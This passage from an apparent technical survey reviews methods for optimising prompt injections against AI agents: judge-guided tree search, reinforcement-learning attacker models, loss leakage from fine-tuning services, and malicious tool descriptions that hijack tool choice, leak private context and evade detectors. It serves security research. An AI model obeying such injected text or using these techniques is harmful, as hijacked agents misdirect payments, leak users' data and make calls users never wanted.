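The search starts with three lines of attack. In each round, the attacker model writes three new injections for every remaining line, and each one goes into the simulated email or document that the agent will read. The judge compares the agent's first response with the user's task and the attacker's goal, and scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent seems to be following the attacker. The search keeps only the eight best injections. The attacker model receives the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls, and uses them to write the next versions. The search stops after five rounds, or earlier if the score is high enough.

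TAP uses the judge's score in place of GCG's loss. On a ten-point scale, the judge can give a higher score to an agent that promises to send the attacker's email but never sends it than to one that ignores the injection, even though neither has been hijacked. A TAP run tests at most about a hundred injections, compared with roughly 205,000 for GCG. TAP probably needs so few because the attacker model proposes whole sentences that already make sense as instructions.

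Although TAP is a black-box method, it requires access to the agent's replies, which someone who emails an injection to a stranger can't read. They would have to run the search on their own account or on a copy of the agent, then plant the finished text and hope the victim's agent behaves the same way. Hofer and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt format.

### Results on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5

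Hofer and colleagues tested TAP on Qwen3-4B with GPT-5 as the attacker model. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts when they tuned the attack text to single tasks, and in 45.2% when they used task-universal text. These rates are nearly twice GCG's, even though GCG had full access to the weights. TAP outperformed GCG in most AgentDojo settings, but task-universal GCG matched or beat it in the email and calendar setting.

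For the task-universal version, the attacker model receives the average score and success rate over the 18 training cases. On Qwen3-4B, the resulting text worked almost as well in the held-out travel setting as on the training cases.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Both kinds of text succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, although Success@4 was about 14% for single-task text and 30% for task-universal text. Dividing the success rate by Success@4 gives a rough estimate of how often attacks succeeded in the cases where they worked at all: about one attempt in three for single-task text and one in six for task-universal text.

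The task-universal text never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting. Travel makes up a quarter of the test cases, so the 30% came from the other three settings, where the attack succeeded at least once in about 40% of cases. New combinations of tasks within those three settings did not lower the success rate. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search had overfitted to the settings rather than to particular tasks. An attacker who knows what kind of agent they face may therefore have a much better chance than one who doesn't.

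The two models were also vulnerable to different kinds of injection. On Qwen3-4B, text that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often succeeded on the first attempt. Such orders mostly failed on GPT-5. Successful attacks on GPT-5 either looked like content the task called for, such as payment details in a bill the user wanted paid, or presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task. In one case, GPT-5 flagged that the account number looked wrong and requested confirmation, but still included the number in its plan.

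GPT-5 often asked the user for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to. This stopped the attack because nobody was there to answer on the attacker's behalf.

### A stronger attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated all the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, writing the injections.

| Target | Type of attack | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
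|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Task-universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Task-universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The choice of attacker model made a moderate difference to single-task attacks and a very large one to task-universal attacks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the weaker model settled on solutions that worked for individual tasks but not for others. In a single-task search, the attacker model can also recover from a poor idea by reading exactly how the agent responded, whereas average scores over 18 cases give it much less information.

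Part of the gap may come from refusals rather than skill, because safety training can make an attacker model refuse to write injections. Some of GPT-5-mini's outputs warned the agent that the text was malicious. Refusals of various kinds made up about 47% of outcomes in early runs with GPT-5-mini, and changes to the set-up reduced this to about 23%. GPT-5 refused less often, so the comparison doesn't isolate its ability to write good attacks.

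If the pattern holds, TAP results will quickly become outdated. A low success rate found with one attacker model is weak evidence of what a better one would achieve, particularly for attacks meant to work on many tasks.

### What a poor judge costs the search

The judge in these experiments, GPT-5-mini, labelled every successful attack correctly, but it also labelled some failed attacks as successful. Only 52.3% of the attacks it labelled successful on Qwen3-4B had really succeeded, and just 29.4% on GPT-5. Its overall accuracy was higher on GPT-5 (85.9% against 53.1%), but only because most attacks on GPT-5 failed and the judge usually labelled those correctly.

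The judge scores only the agent's first response, so the score doesn't reflect whether an agent that agrees to help the attacker will go on to make a correct tool call. This is a fair way to reward partial progress, but TAP stops when the score passes a threshold, so the search may end too soon, with an injection that gets the agent to agree but not to make the correct call. Hofer and colleagues think a better-calibrated judge could make the attack substantially stronger, in which case the TAP figures understate what the method can do.

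### Training the attacker model

TAP doesn't change the attacker model's weights, so the model starts afresh with every new search. Reinforcement learning updates the weights by rewarding the model for injections that work, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

The attacker model is called the policy in this setting, written $\pi_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Given an attacker's goal $g$, it assigns a probability to every possible injection $x$. The reward $r(x,g)$ is 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the weights that give the highest average reward:

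$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid g)}\big[r(x, g)\big]$$

Training uses gradients, but only those of the attacker model, which the attacker owns. The target only has to show whether the attack worked.

Three recent methods all start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers had already used to improve mathematical reasoning. For each goal, the policy writes a group of injections, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

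$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from injection $i$. If only one injection in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38.

If all eight injections fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing. This usually happens with a well-defended target. If one injection in a thousand works at first, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. The three methods differ mainly in how they get a usable training signal when successes are this rare.

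### RL-Hammer: learning on an easier target

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker model based on Llama-3.1-8B. With plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B but almost never against models with defences. Training it on the undefended model first didn't help, because it became too specialised and its injections failed on stronger targets such as GPT-4o.

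RL-Hammer tests every injection on an easy target and a hard one at the same time. An injection that works on both earns a reward of 1. One that works only on the hard target earns $\alpha$, and one that works only on the easy target earns $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Early in training, almost all the reward comes from the easy target. Some of the tricks the policy learns on it also work on the hard target. These earn more reward, so the policy shifts towards them.

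Wen and colleagues made two smaller changes. Standard GRPO penalises the policy for moving far from the original model, and they removed this penalty because it limited the attacker. They also rewarded the policy only when the injection followed a fixed format, since the policy otherwise tended to produce very long, repetitive text.

The main tests of RL-Hammer used InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo. The agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use, and the test covers a single decision. On 100 held-out cases, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o, 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% on GPT-5. Hand-written injections succeeded at most 5% of the time on any of these models. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its results for Claude Sonnet 4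 and GPT-5 are below that.

On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer's success rates fell to 51% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But even when Wen and colleagues gave the agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, the agents completed only 63% and 40% of them. RL-Hammer's success rate was therefore about four fifths of the rate for ordinary requests on GPT-4o, and about two thirds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

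*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes an InjecAgent case in which the user asks the agent to open a recipe page that contains a request to transfer $500. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the request alone. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer kept the request word for word and added sentences claiming that the transfer was already authorised, and Llama-3.1-8B made the transfer.

RL-Hammer tends to leave the attacker's goal unchanged and put readable sentences before and after it. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then reuse those sentences by hand, without the attacker model. Because the text reads normally, a perplexity filter caught none of it, compared with 85% of GCG's text. A language model asked to spot injections caught 85% of RL-Hammer's, but after the researchers retrained the attack with an added reward for fooling that model, none of the four detectors they tried caught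 anything. The retrained attack still succeeded 97% of the time, but apparently on the undefended Llama model, so the result doesn't show how well it could evade detection and beat a hard target at the same time.

A trained policy also tends to settle on one trick. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding variety, and the policy earned the extra reward by changing the capitalisation or opening with irrelevant questions.

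Queries are the main resource this training uses. With 310 training goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes through the data, a training run produces about 99,000 injections and tests each on at least two models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor might notice this many attacks and ban the account.

### Learning to Inject: ranking the failures

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, get a signal from the failures themselves. Their method, AutoInject, keeps a record of the best attack text found so far. For each new attempt, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the two texts and gives a probability that the new one is better. This score enters the reward:

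$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}$$

The first term records whether the attack worked, the second records whether the agent also completed the user's task, and the third is the comparison score. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set their relative importance. Eight failed attempts now get eight different rewards, and GRPO can learn from those differences.

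The comparison score is only GPT-4o-mini's estimate of what will work, and the target might respond differently. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the score's weight during training so that real successes count for more once they begin to appear.

The attacker is a small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained separately on each pair of user task and attacker's goal, with at most 260 queries per pair. It writes only a suffix, which is appended to a fixed, readable instruction. The table compares its results on AgentDojo with those of the best of six hand-written attacks.

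| Target | Best hand-written attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only, with an extra filter) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

AutoInject also succeeded in 21.9% of cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions. The best hand-written attack succeeded in 3.1%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 1 successes in 32 cases, so the result shows that the defence can fail but gives only a rough estimate of how often.

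These rates probably aren't equivalent to TAP's. AutoInject makes up to 260 attempts per case and stops once it finds a text that achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's. The simplest version tested in the paper just picks the best of many attempts. The rates therefore seem closer to the share of cases where the search found a working text than to the chance that a single planted email will work. This selection may also help explain why GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack but only 80.4% without one. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward for completing the user's task.

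Removing parts of the method in the banking setting showed what each contributed. On GPT-4.1-nano, repeated sampling with neither training nor comparison scores reached 90.5%, and the full method reached 97.7%. On GPT-5-nano, sampling alone reached 17.4%, training without comparison scores reached 25.0%, and the full method reached 36.6%. The full method's gain over sampling alone was therefore much larger on GPT-5-nano, the harder target, at 19.2 percentage points compared with 7.2 on GPT-4.1-nano.

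The paper's claim that AutoInject outperforms TAP is weaker than it looks. On Qwen3-4B, it reports 42.5% for AutoInject and 36.6% for TAP. Hofer and colleagues got the same TAP result with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, but with GPT-5 they got 44.6%, slightly more than AutoInject. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly has a language model alter the best attacks found so far, scored 40.0%, only two fewer successes than AutoInject on 80 test pairs. AutoInject's advantage is clearer on GPT-5-nano in the banking setting, where it reached 36.6% and the evolutionary search reached 13.9%.

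### PISmith: making more of rare successes

Another approach keeps the success-or-failure reward but changes how training uses it. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why plain GRPO fails on strong defences. First, when a few injections happen to succeed, the policy copies them too closely and its outputs become nearly identical, so it stops finding new attacks. Second, even if the policy keeps exploring, the many failures dilute what it can learn from each success. In the earlier example, the seven failures together carried as much weight as the one success.

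Their method, PISmith, addresses the first problem with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a permanent bonus would push the policy towards random text. The bonus is larger when successful attacks are rare.

For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor that grows as the success rate falls:

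$$\text{factor} = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar{r}}{\tau} \qquad \text{when } \bar{r} < \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate at which the extra weight disappears. With a maximum factor $\gamma_{\max}$ of 5 and, for illustration, a $\tau$ of 0.5, the only success in a group of eight gets a factor of 4, which raises its advantage from 2.65 to about 10.6. The failures keep their original weight.

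Yin and colleagues tested the two changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the defended model that AutoInject attacked. Across 13 benchmarks of question answering and similar text tasks, plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts. The extra weight alone raised this to 9%, the entropy bonus alone to 57%, and both together to 87%. Too little exploration was evidently the main obstacle, and the extra weight helped little until the policy had successes to learn from.

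They also ran the competing methods on InjecAgent. The table gives success rates for single attempts.

| Target | TAP | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 3% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54% | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 8% | 11% | 86% | 95% |

Most of the gain here comes from addressing rare successes in some way, since RL-Hammer's solution works nearly as well as PISmith's. On AgentDojo, PISmith's single-attempt success rates were lower, at 62% for GPT-4o-mini, 64% for GPT-4.1-nano and 24% for GPT-5-nano. Allowing ten injections per case raised these to 78%, 81% and 38%. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on the email and calendar setting and tested it on all four settings, including the one used for training.

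When Yin and colleagues made the attacker's training more varied by adding tasks from a second agent benchmark, its single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano rose from 24% to 52%. The lower rate was therefore partly due to the attacker's limited training rather than GPT-5-nano's resistance.

A separate group, which built the defensive training system PIPETTE, compared the two trained attackers on Qwen3-4B. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith produced 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer 4,282, but by the researchers' measure, both found little that was new after the early part of training. PISmith's entropy bonus rewards varied wording, but thousands of differently worded injections can still rely on the same idea.

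### A loss from the vendor's own service

Some vendors withhold a model's weights but reveal some numbers about the model in addition to its answers. For example, some offer fine-tuning, a service that trains a private copy of the model on a customer's pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The service reports a training loss, which measures how far the model was from producing each desired output.

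*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that this number is close to the loss an attacker wants. If the customer sets the learning rate (the size of each training step) near zero, the model hardly changes, so the reported loss approximates $-\log P(y \mid [c;x])$ for the original model. An attacker can submit many candidate injections as training examples, see which has the lowest loss, and build the next set from it. The service shuffled the results, but the researchers recovered the original order with errors in only 7–8% of positions.

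The attacks targeted two of Google's Gemini models on 40 test cases. The attack text had 20 optimised tokens on each side of a readable, hand-written injection.

| Target | Injection alone | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | about 65% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82% |

In the middle column, the search ran as usual but with random numbers in place of the losses. It still beat the plain injection, probably because Labunets and colleagues scored the text from every round and kept the best. Using the real losses added about 21 points on both models.

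This is consistent with the GCG experiment with random token proposals, where the search still used the loss to choose among candidates. Being able to score candidates seems to matter more than using gradients to propose them.

Each case required 90 fine-tuning requests, which took about 16 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The service was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. The target output in each test case was text, such as a false summary or a link to a phishing site, so the success rates don't measure how often the method would produce a working tool call.

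Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google ruled out very low learning rates and required the service to process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. When the attack became public, Google gave only a general comment, quoted by Android Authority, that defending against such attacks was "an ongoing priority". The fix also gives ordinary customers less control over their training and less detail in the results.

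### Access, cost and readability

The methods require quite different things from an attacker. The success rates in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the attacker must see | Reported cost | Attack text | Example of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Hofer and colleagues | Weights and gradients | 1.5 GPU-hours per case, 21.9 for task-universal text | Mostly noise around a readable goal | 24% on Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo |
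| Fun-tuning, Labunets and colleagues | Losses from a fine-tuning service | 90 requests and 16–60 hours per case | Mostly noise around a readable instruction | 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro, text answers |
| TAP, Hofer and colleagues | The agent's replies and tool calls | 0.6 hours per case, 2.4 for task-universal text | Ordinary prose | 45% on Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo |
| RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues | Whether each attack worked, on two or more models | About 99,000 injections in training | Ordinary prose | 51% on GPT-4o, AgentDojo |
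| AutoInject, Chen and colleagues | Whether each attack worked | Up to 260 queries per case | Readable instruction with a learned suffix | 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo |
| PISmith, Yin and colleagues | Whether each attack worked | Fewer queries than TAP, according to its developers | Prose, kept coherent by the limit on the entropy bonus | 62% on GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo |

The computation an attack needs depends on how many victims the attacker targets. TAP's single-task search has to run again for each case, while an attacker model takes a lot of computation to train but can then write injections for new goals in seconds. TAP can also produce task-universal text, which takes little computation because one 2.4-hour search yields wording that anyone can reuse.

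The attacker also has to avoid notice while searching. A vendor could plausibly spot tens of thousands of failed injections from one account, but would have more trouble spotting the hundred or so that TAP needs. Labunets and colleagues say that their fine-tuning jobs looked no different from legitimate ones.

Injections written in prose pass perplexity filters, but a person may notice an order to the agent in the middle of an email. The injections that worked on GPT-5 avoid this problem too, because they look like part of an ordinary document. AutoInject's suffixes are less predictable. One recurring pattern, built around a single odd word, worked on up to 70 pairs of tasks and goals on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues trace this pattern to the examples they gave the attacker model.

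Reliability is the hardest to compare because success rates depend heavily on the benchmark. PISmith's success rate on GPT-5-nano was 95% on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. TAP's 4.5% on GPT-5 comes from AgentDojo and RL-Hammer's 72% from InjecAgent, so much of that gap may reflect the number of tools and steps involved rather than the quality of the attacks.

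## Attacks written into tool descriptions

Most of the attacks described so far are hidden in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a payment record. But an agent also reads a description of each tool it can use, written by whoever published the tool. An attacker who gets a tool into the agent's collection can therefore influence the agent before it starts the user's task.

### How an agent chooses a tool

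Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone publish a server offering one or more tools. Users find servers in public directories and install them. The agent's software copies the name, description and arguments of every installed tool into the model's input.

Models choose less accurately as the list of tools grows. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 81.7% with 10 tools to 62.5% with 40. Systems with thousands of tools therefore add a retrieval step, as *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains. A retriever converts the user's request and all the tool descriptions into embeddings, then gives the model only the few descriptions closest to the request. The model compares these and picks a tool.

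The model normally reads a tool's description before the call and the returned message afterwards, but doesn't see the tool's code. A tool that reports the weather correctly and also copies the user's data therefore looks to the model like any other weather tool.

Attackers can write a tool description to get their tool chosen over a legitimate one, to make the agent send private information to their tool, or to cause tool calls that the user's request doesn't need. All of these attacks require the attacker's tool to be in the agent's collection. The researchers added it themselves, so their success rates don't account for the chance that a victim never installs it.

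### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues released ToolHijacker in April 2025. It assumes the attacker can't query the target system. The attacker chooses a task, such as checking the weather, and builds an imitation of the system from five example requests, some invented tools and surrogate models.

The attack description has two parts. The first resembles the requests, so that the retriever selects the tool, and the second makes the model choose it. In the gradient-free version, a language model writes the first part as a summary of what a tool would have to do to answer the five requests. A tree search similar to TAP then finds the second part, keeping the variants that get the tool chosen for the most requests.

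The gradient-based version swaps tokens instead. It first moves the description closer to the requests in the retriever's embedding space, then makes the surrogate model more likely to name the attacker's tool. Its loss penalises high perplexity and counts the tool's name twice, much as Fu and colleagues put extra weight on a call's opening syntax.

The attack works best with both parts. In a test of the gradient-free version on one task, the model chose the tool for 99% of requests when it had the full description. With only the first part, the retriever always selected the tool, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. With only the second part, the success rate fell to 63%, mostly because the retriever often left the tool out.

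The main tests covered seven tasks per dataset, each with 100 differently worded requests. The table gives success rates on GPT-4o, which the researchers did not use in the search.

| Attack | MetaTool (199 honest tools) | ToolBench (9,650 honest tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written injection | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-based | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 96.4% | 85.1% |

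Hand-written injections mostly failed because they had little to do with the user's request, so the retriever rarely selected them. PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that retrieve documents, is designed to be retrieved, and it came within about five points of ToolHijacker on the larger dataset. Attacking the model's choice of tool as well therefore gave a large advantage on the smaller dataset but only a small one on the larger.

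Success ranged from 70% to 100% across all eight target models, with the lowest rate for the gradient-based version on Claude 3 Haiku. The choice of surrogate mattered much more when the search used gradients. In a check on a single task, gradient-based text optimised on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama-3-70B, while text optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded on all of them. The gradient-free version averaged at least 94% success across the targets with each of the eight surrogates. It probably transfers more easily because it consists of ordinary sentences, which different models process in similar ways.

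### TSA

Dai and colleagues' October 2026 paper describes the tool-spoofing attack (TSA), which starts from the description of a real, harmless tool. Attackers offer a tool with the same function and search for a description that makes agents choose their tool over the original.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes ten versions of the tool's description, eight of which end with a sentence urging the agent to choose the tool. A surrogate agent built on Llama-3.3-70B then receives a request and a list of tools. It can choose the attacker's tool, the original, an unrelated tool or none, and Qwen3-8B revises the description differently in each case. Qwen3-8B also receives examples of descriptions that worked and descriptions that failed. It makes small changes after a success and larger ones after repeated failures. The search returns the successful description with the lowest perplexity and takes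 about four and a half minutes per tool.

The table compares TSA with ToolHijacker, which Dai and colleagues reran in their own tests. Each agent had ten tools to choose from. TSABench is Dai and colleagues' collection of 144 tools from real MCP servers.

| Agent's model | TSABench: ToolHijacker | TSABench: TSA | MetaTool: ToolHijacker | MetaTool: TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (used in the search) | 75.2% | 88.7% | 83.0% | 87.9% |
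| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 42.6% | 90.8% | 58.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.6% | 79.4% | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.6% | 75.2% | 62.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 92.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 92.13% is TSA's best result in the eight transfer tests, from GPT-5 on TSABench. TSA averaged 81.9% across the tests, compared with 67.7% for ToolHijacker. Its advantage over ToolHijacker ranged from 48 points on one model to less than two on GPT-5 with MetaTool.

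These percentages need a different baseline from most attack success rates because the attacker's tool does the same job as the original. An agent with no preference between the two would choose the attacker's about half the time it picked a suitable tool. Llama-3.3-70B picked the right TSABench tool 81.7% of the time without an attack, so an even split would give the attacker about 41%. Two of the rival attacks in the paper scored 43% and 48%, so they may have had almost no effect. One rewrites the description in the style of an advertisement, and the other wraps it in tags that mark it as important.

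The agent chose TSA's tool 75.9% of the time when three honest tools could also handle the request, whereas an even split would have given it at most 25%. The agent also chose TSA's description 50.4% of the time from a list containing the original and the descriptions from all five attacks.

### Getting private information into the arguments

Even when an agent chooses a malicious tool, the tool receives only the arguments that the model writes. A weather tool might get only the name of a city. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack that also makes the agent pass the tool the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of installed tools.

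The attack descriptions present the tool as the normal starting point for every request in some area, such as email, and as needing complete information to give correct results. They don't order the agent to hand anything over, but the model is likely to include the information when it fills in the arguments because the tool appears to require it.

An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning writes the tool's name and description. Training uses 800 simulated users, and the reward for each attempt is:

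$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{arg}} & \text{if the agent chooses the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{arg}}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the private information appears in the arguments. For prompts and conversations, it combines word-for-word similarity with a check that the arguments and the private text have similar lengths. The total reward is about 1 when the agent chooses the tool but passes it nothing useful, and 2 when the agent passes it a perfect copy. The attacker model can therefore learn to make the agent choose the tool before it learns to extract much.

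On agents built on Qwen3-8B, the model used in training, the attack for stealing tool lists got its tool chosen for 86% of new users. When it was chosen, the arguments passed to it contained an average of 65% of the installed tools' names. Multiplying the two gives an average leak of about 56% of tool names across all users. The same calculation gives 20% for ToolHijacker and 36% for ObliInjection, which needs the model's weights. Jia and colleagues adapted both attacks from other tasks.

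User prompts seem to leak much more easily. A crude hand-written injection got its tool chosen for only 14% of users, but when the agent called the tool, the arguments closely matched the user's prompt, with a similarity of 0.84 out of 1. A tool often needs most of the request to do its job, so the agent may pass it on even when the injection is crude.

The next table shows how well the attack on conversation history transferred. Similarity counts only the cases where the agent chose the tool.

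| Agent's model | Tool chosen | Similarity to the real history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (used in training) | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 22% | 0.77 |

The last row comes from a separate test on a commercial coding agent. The attack model was trained against Qwen3.5-9B, and the agent had 20 tools, compared with a few in the other tests. Jia and colleagues found that extra tools make the attack less effective, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is more resistant. The result does suggest that the rates above 60% are a poor guide to real products with many tools.

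A malicious tool can also request more information in its output. In *Mimicking the Familiar*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a travel-booking agent that holds separate logins for a hotel and an airline. The flight-booking tool's output tells the agent to call the tool again and include the hotel login. Their system, AutoCMD, predicts what information earlier tools probably handled and words the request to fit. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on three agent systems that it had not trained on. Checking the tool's description would miss this attack because the instruction arrives in the tool's output.

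### Calls nobody asked for

ToolCommander, an earlier system introduced in *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024), combined tool descriptions with malicious outputs to trigger unnecessary calls. In the first stage, the attacker publishes tools that collect users' requests. In the second, the attacker writes descriptions of new tools to match those requests. When an agent calls one of the new tools, the tool returns a claim that other tools are broken or an instruction to call a particular tool next. That next tool can be an unmodified commercial product, such as an email checker, whose owner gains business from the extra calls.

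The first stage captured up to 91.7% of requests, with GPT-4o mini and a general-purpose retriever whose internals the attacker could see. With a retriever built for finding tools, the rate on the same requests was 56.3%. The researchers used one hand-written set of instructions for all three models they tested, but the results varied greatly between models. On requests about YouTube, with the general-purpose retriever, the attack captured 75% on GPT-4o mini, 61% on Llama 3 and 14% on Qwen2.

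The paper also reports success rates of 100% for blocking tools and triggering unnecessary calls, but these rates cover only cases where the agent had already called the attacker's tool. For unnecessary calls, the retriever must also have selected the tool the attacker wanted to promote. On new requests, with GPT-4o mini and the specialised retriever, the success rates for unnecessary calls were 39%, 20% and 6% on the three topics. Multiplying these rates by how often the agent called the attacker's tool gives at most about 15%, 9% and 3% of all requests. Getting an agent to make an extra call was therefore much harder than replacing a call it was already going to make.

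### An honest vendor with the same optimiser

Suppose a company uses a search like TSA to improve the description of a harmless translation tool that works well, and agents begin to choose it over a competitor's. The method is the same as in the attack, and the text could be too. One of TSA's winning descriptions could easily appear on a product page, since it mostly repeats the original and adds that the tool is reliable and precise.

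This isn't tool misuse as defined earlier, because the user asked for a translation and got one. Whether it is fair depends on how the new description gets the tool chosen. If the search finds that agents respond to a list of supported languages, and the list is accurate, the vendor has influenced the agent with useful information, and users may get a more suitable tool.

If the search finds that agents respond to the word "reliable", the ranking becomes unfair. A worse tool could use the same word, so the word is not evidence of which tool is better. The competitor loses business, and the user may get a slower or more expensive service, even though the translation is acceptable.

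A tool description becomes an attack if the call it prompts does something the user would have refused, such as sending a confidential document to a third party. False claims about price or accuracy are harder to classify. For example, a user who wanted a translation might have refused a translation tool if they had known its real price or accuracy, so the call is arguably misuse even though the tool produces a translation.

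A detector that reads only the description can't reliably tell these cases apart. If the vendor sold the tool, the new owner could add code that keeps a copy of every document and leave the description unchanged. The detector would give the same verdict before and after the sale, so it would either miss the attack or flag an honest company's tool. Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform to check that the attack was feasible, and in their simulation the agent always chose it. Flagging that server's description as malware would have been wrong, although a harmful tool could have the same description.

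Detectors can still catch crude attacks. The example that Dai and colleagues generated with ToolHijacker orders the agent, partly in capital letters, to always choose the tool, although Shi and colleagues say the attack's descriptions contain no obvious instructions. A language model used as a detector caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on TSABench and none of TSA's. Across five detectors and two datasets, the highest detection rate for TSA was 6.4%. The detectors also missed nearly all the descriptions from two weaker attacks that use promotional language, so ordinary marketing prose may be enough to evade them.

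Stricter detection causes false positives. Dai and colleagues tried another detector, PromptLocate, but left it out of their comparison because it flagged every harmless description as malicious. It looks for instructions to an agent, which normal tool descriptions also contain because they explain how to use the tool.

People had similar trouble. When twenty participants ranked descriptions by how suspicious they looked, TSA's descriptions and the originals had almost the same average rank. The study was too small to show that nobody could tell them apart, but a user who sees such a description in a confirmation window has little reason to reject it.

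ContextLeak's descriptions are harder to judge because they openly request private information that a legitimate tool may also need. For example, a translation tool needs the document, and a scheduling assistant may need earlier messages. Four detectors missed 97% to 100% of these descriptions. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the arguments of each call for sensitive information, but note that strict filtering would also block legitimate uses.

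## Whether attacks carry over from one model to another

An attacker who can't search for an attack prompt on the target model can search on a surrogate model and hope the result transfers. Reported transfer rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation is due to how closely the two models are related and how researchers chose the attacks they tested.

### Four kinds of transfer

An attack optimised on one model, the surrogate, may have to work against a product built on a closely related model, another model in the same family, a model from a different family, or the same model doing a new task.

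A sibling product has instructions and software that the attack was not optimised against, but its model may be almost identical to the surrogate. The tests on Le Chat were of this kind. A model family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way and released in several sizes or versions, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. These models usually share a tokeniser and much of their training data, so they have more in common than models from different families, such as Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.

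Attacks transfer well between similar tasks. Wang and colleagues optimised each ObliInjection text on ten tasks of one type, such as summarising the reviews of ten products, then tested it on 90 more of the same type. Success on the new tasks averaged 96% to 98% across seven open models, one to four points lower than on the tasks used for optimisation. Transfer to a different setting is harder. Hofer and colleagues' task-universal text failed on GPT-5 in the travel setting.

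### The early claim and the first doubts

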